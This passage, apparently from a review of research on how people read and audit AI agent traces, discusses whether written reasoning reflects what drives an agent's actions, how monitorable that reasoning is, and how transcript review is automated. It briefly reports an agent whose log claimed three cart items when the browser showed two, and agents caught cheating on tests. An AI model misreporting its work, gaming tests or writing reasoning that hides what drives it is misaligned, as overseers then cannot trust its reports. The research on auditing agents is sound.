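It is doubtful that the reasoning in a trace is a true record of how the agent worked, though the studies above treat the whole trace as one. A model writes its reasoning before it acts, and the words become part of the input for the next step, so they can influence the action. But the text leaves out a great deal of the computation the network does for each word. A model could settle on the famous Yankee because his name occurs so often in its training data, then write a sensible paragraph about his statistics. A reader couldn't tell from the paragraph whether it had affected the answer.

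OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that the written reasoning of its flagship model, GPT-6 Astra, is harder to monitor than that of the model's predecessor, and concludes that auditors need methods beyond reading this reasoning.

Experimenters can partly test whether an agent's written reasoning decides its actions by editing that reasoning. If it names the player with the most walks, they can substitute another player's name and run the next step many times. If the agent keeps looking up the first player, the written name did not decide the action. If it switches, the name can change the action, though something else may have led the model to write the original name. The edited reasoning may also be unlike anything the model would write, and Atrey and colleagues' work raises the same objection about impossible game screens.

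Readers may not see the original reasoning at all. *ReTrace* (2025) draws long reasoning as a set of phases. It used only DeepSeek-R1 because few models with downloadable weights exposed their whole reasoning at the time. A second language model groups and summarises the steps and can misinterpret them. The display links each group to the original words, but readers have to open the links to check for errors.

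Actions are easier to verify. When an agent's written account and the website disagree, the website is the better evidence. In one of Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues' sessions, a participant added garlic puffs and fries to a pizza order. The agent's log listed three items in the cart, and the participant believed it, but the browser showed two.

### More text than anyone can read

A single trace can run to hundreds of thousands of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) examined a security incident in July 2026 that left more than 70,000 messages and files from about 1,200 agents. Reading them at one minute each would take one person about 29 forty-hour weeks. The investigators also had about 1,300 extremely long transcripts, and they delegated much of the analysis to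 what they call "often-unreliable AI agents".

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) advises people to read at least a few agent transcripts themselves, chosen for example by length or by whether the agent passed. It also describes how language models can partly automate the review of the rest. *Analyzing Transcripts from AI Agent Evaluations*, from the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), describes using tools based on language models to find cases where agents had cheated on tests.

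People who read a few transcripts learn what the data look like but will probably miss rare faults, as they would if they watched a few minutes of unedited video. A model can read every run, but someone then has to check the model. Suppose 100 of 10,000 runs are faulty, and the model flags 90 of the faulty runs and 5% of the sound ones. A person who reads all 585 flagged runs will find that about 15% are faulty. The other 9,415 runs include the 10 faulty ones that the model missed, and she would have to read more than 900 of them to expect to find one.

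How much people must read also depends on the agent, even when agents are about equally accurate. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) describes two systems whose accuracy without human help differed by only 0.3 percentage points. For the systems to reach 76% reliability, people had to review 39.2% of the first system's work and 29.6% of the second's. The second may have needed less review because it gave better signs of where it had gone wrong.

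### Do the findings about game players carry over?

Some findings about heat maps plausibly carry over to agents built on language models. People were confident in wrong readings of both heat maps and finished code. Reassuring displays also seem to mislead people in a similar way. The Pong agent's heat map was bright at everything a good player would watch, and the browser agent visited the sort of pages a careful person would visit. In both cases, viewers needed to look for a mistake but had no reason to, because the behaviour they saw looked sensible.

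Choosing important moments is harder to transfer to language-model agents. HIGHLIGHTS picks them by the gap between action values, which these agents usually don't compute. A program could estimate something similar by restarting a run several times from each message and measuring how often it succeeds. If success fell from 60% before one of the Orchestrator's instructions to 10% after it, that instruction would be a good place to start reading. Restarting ten times from each of the 71 messages would take 710 partial runs. None of the user studies here tested whether people judge an agent better from moments chosen this way.

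Contrasting two versions of an agent helped people in the gridworld study, but this is also untested for agents built on language models. Several trace viewers can show runs side by side, but their evaluations don't establish whether people then choose the more reliable agent. The controlled studies varied the displays, plans or faults, but participants didn't choose between agents of known reliability. In the coding study, two thirds of the agent's first attempts were defective by design, so the study couldn't measure how much people would trust an agent that usually succeeds.

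*Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) lists trust calibration among the topics that still need research. One open question is whether people would calibrate their trust better if they saw reliability figures from tests instead of the agent's own statements of confidence, which can be badly calibrated. The paper also proposes following users over time to see whether their trust approaches the agent's real reliability. Each person completed only six tasks in the two largest studies described here.
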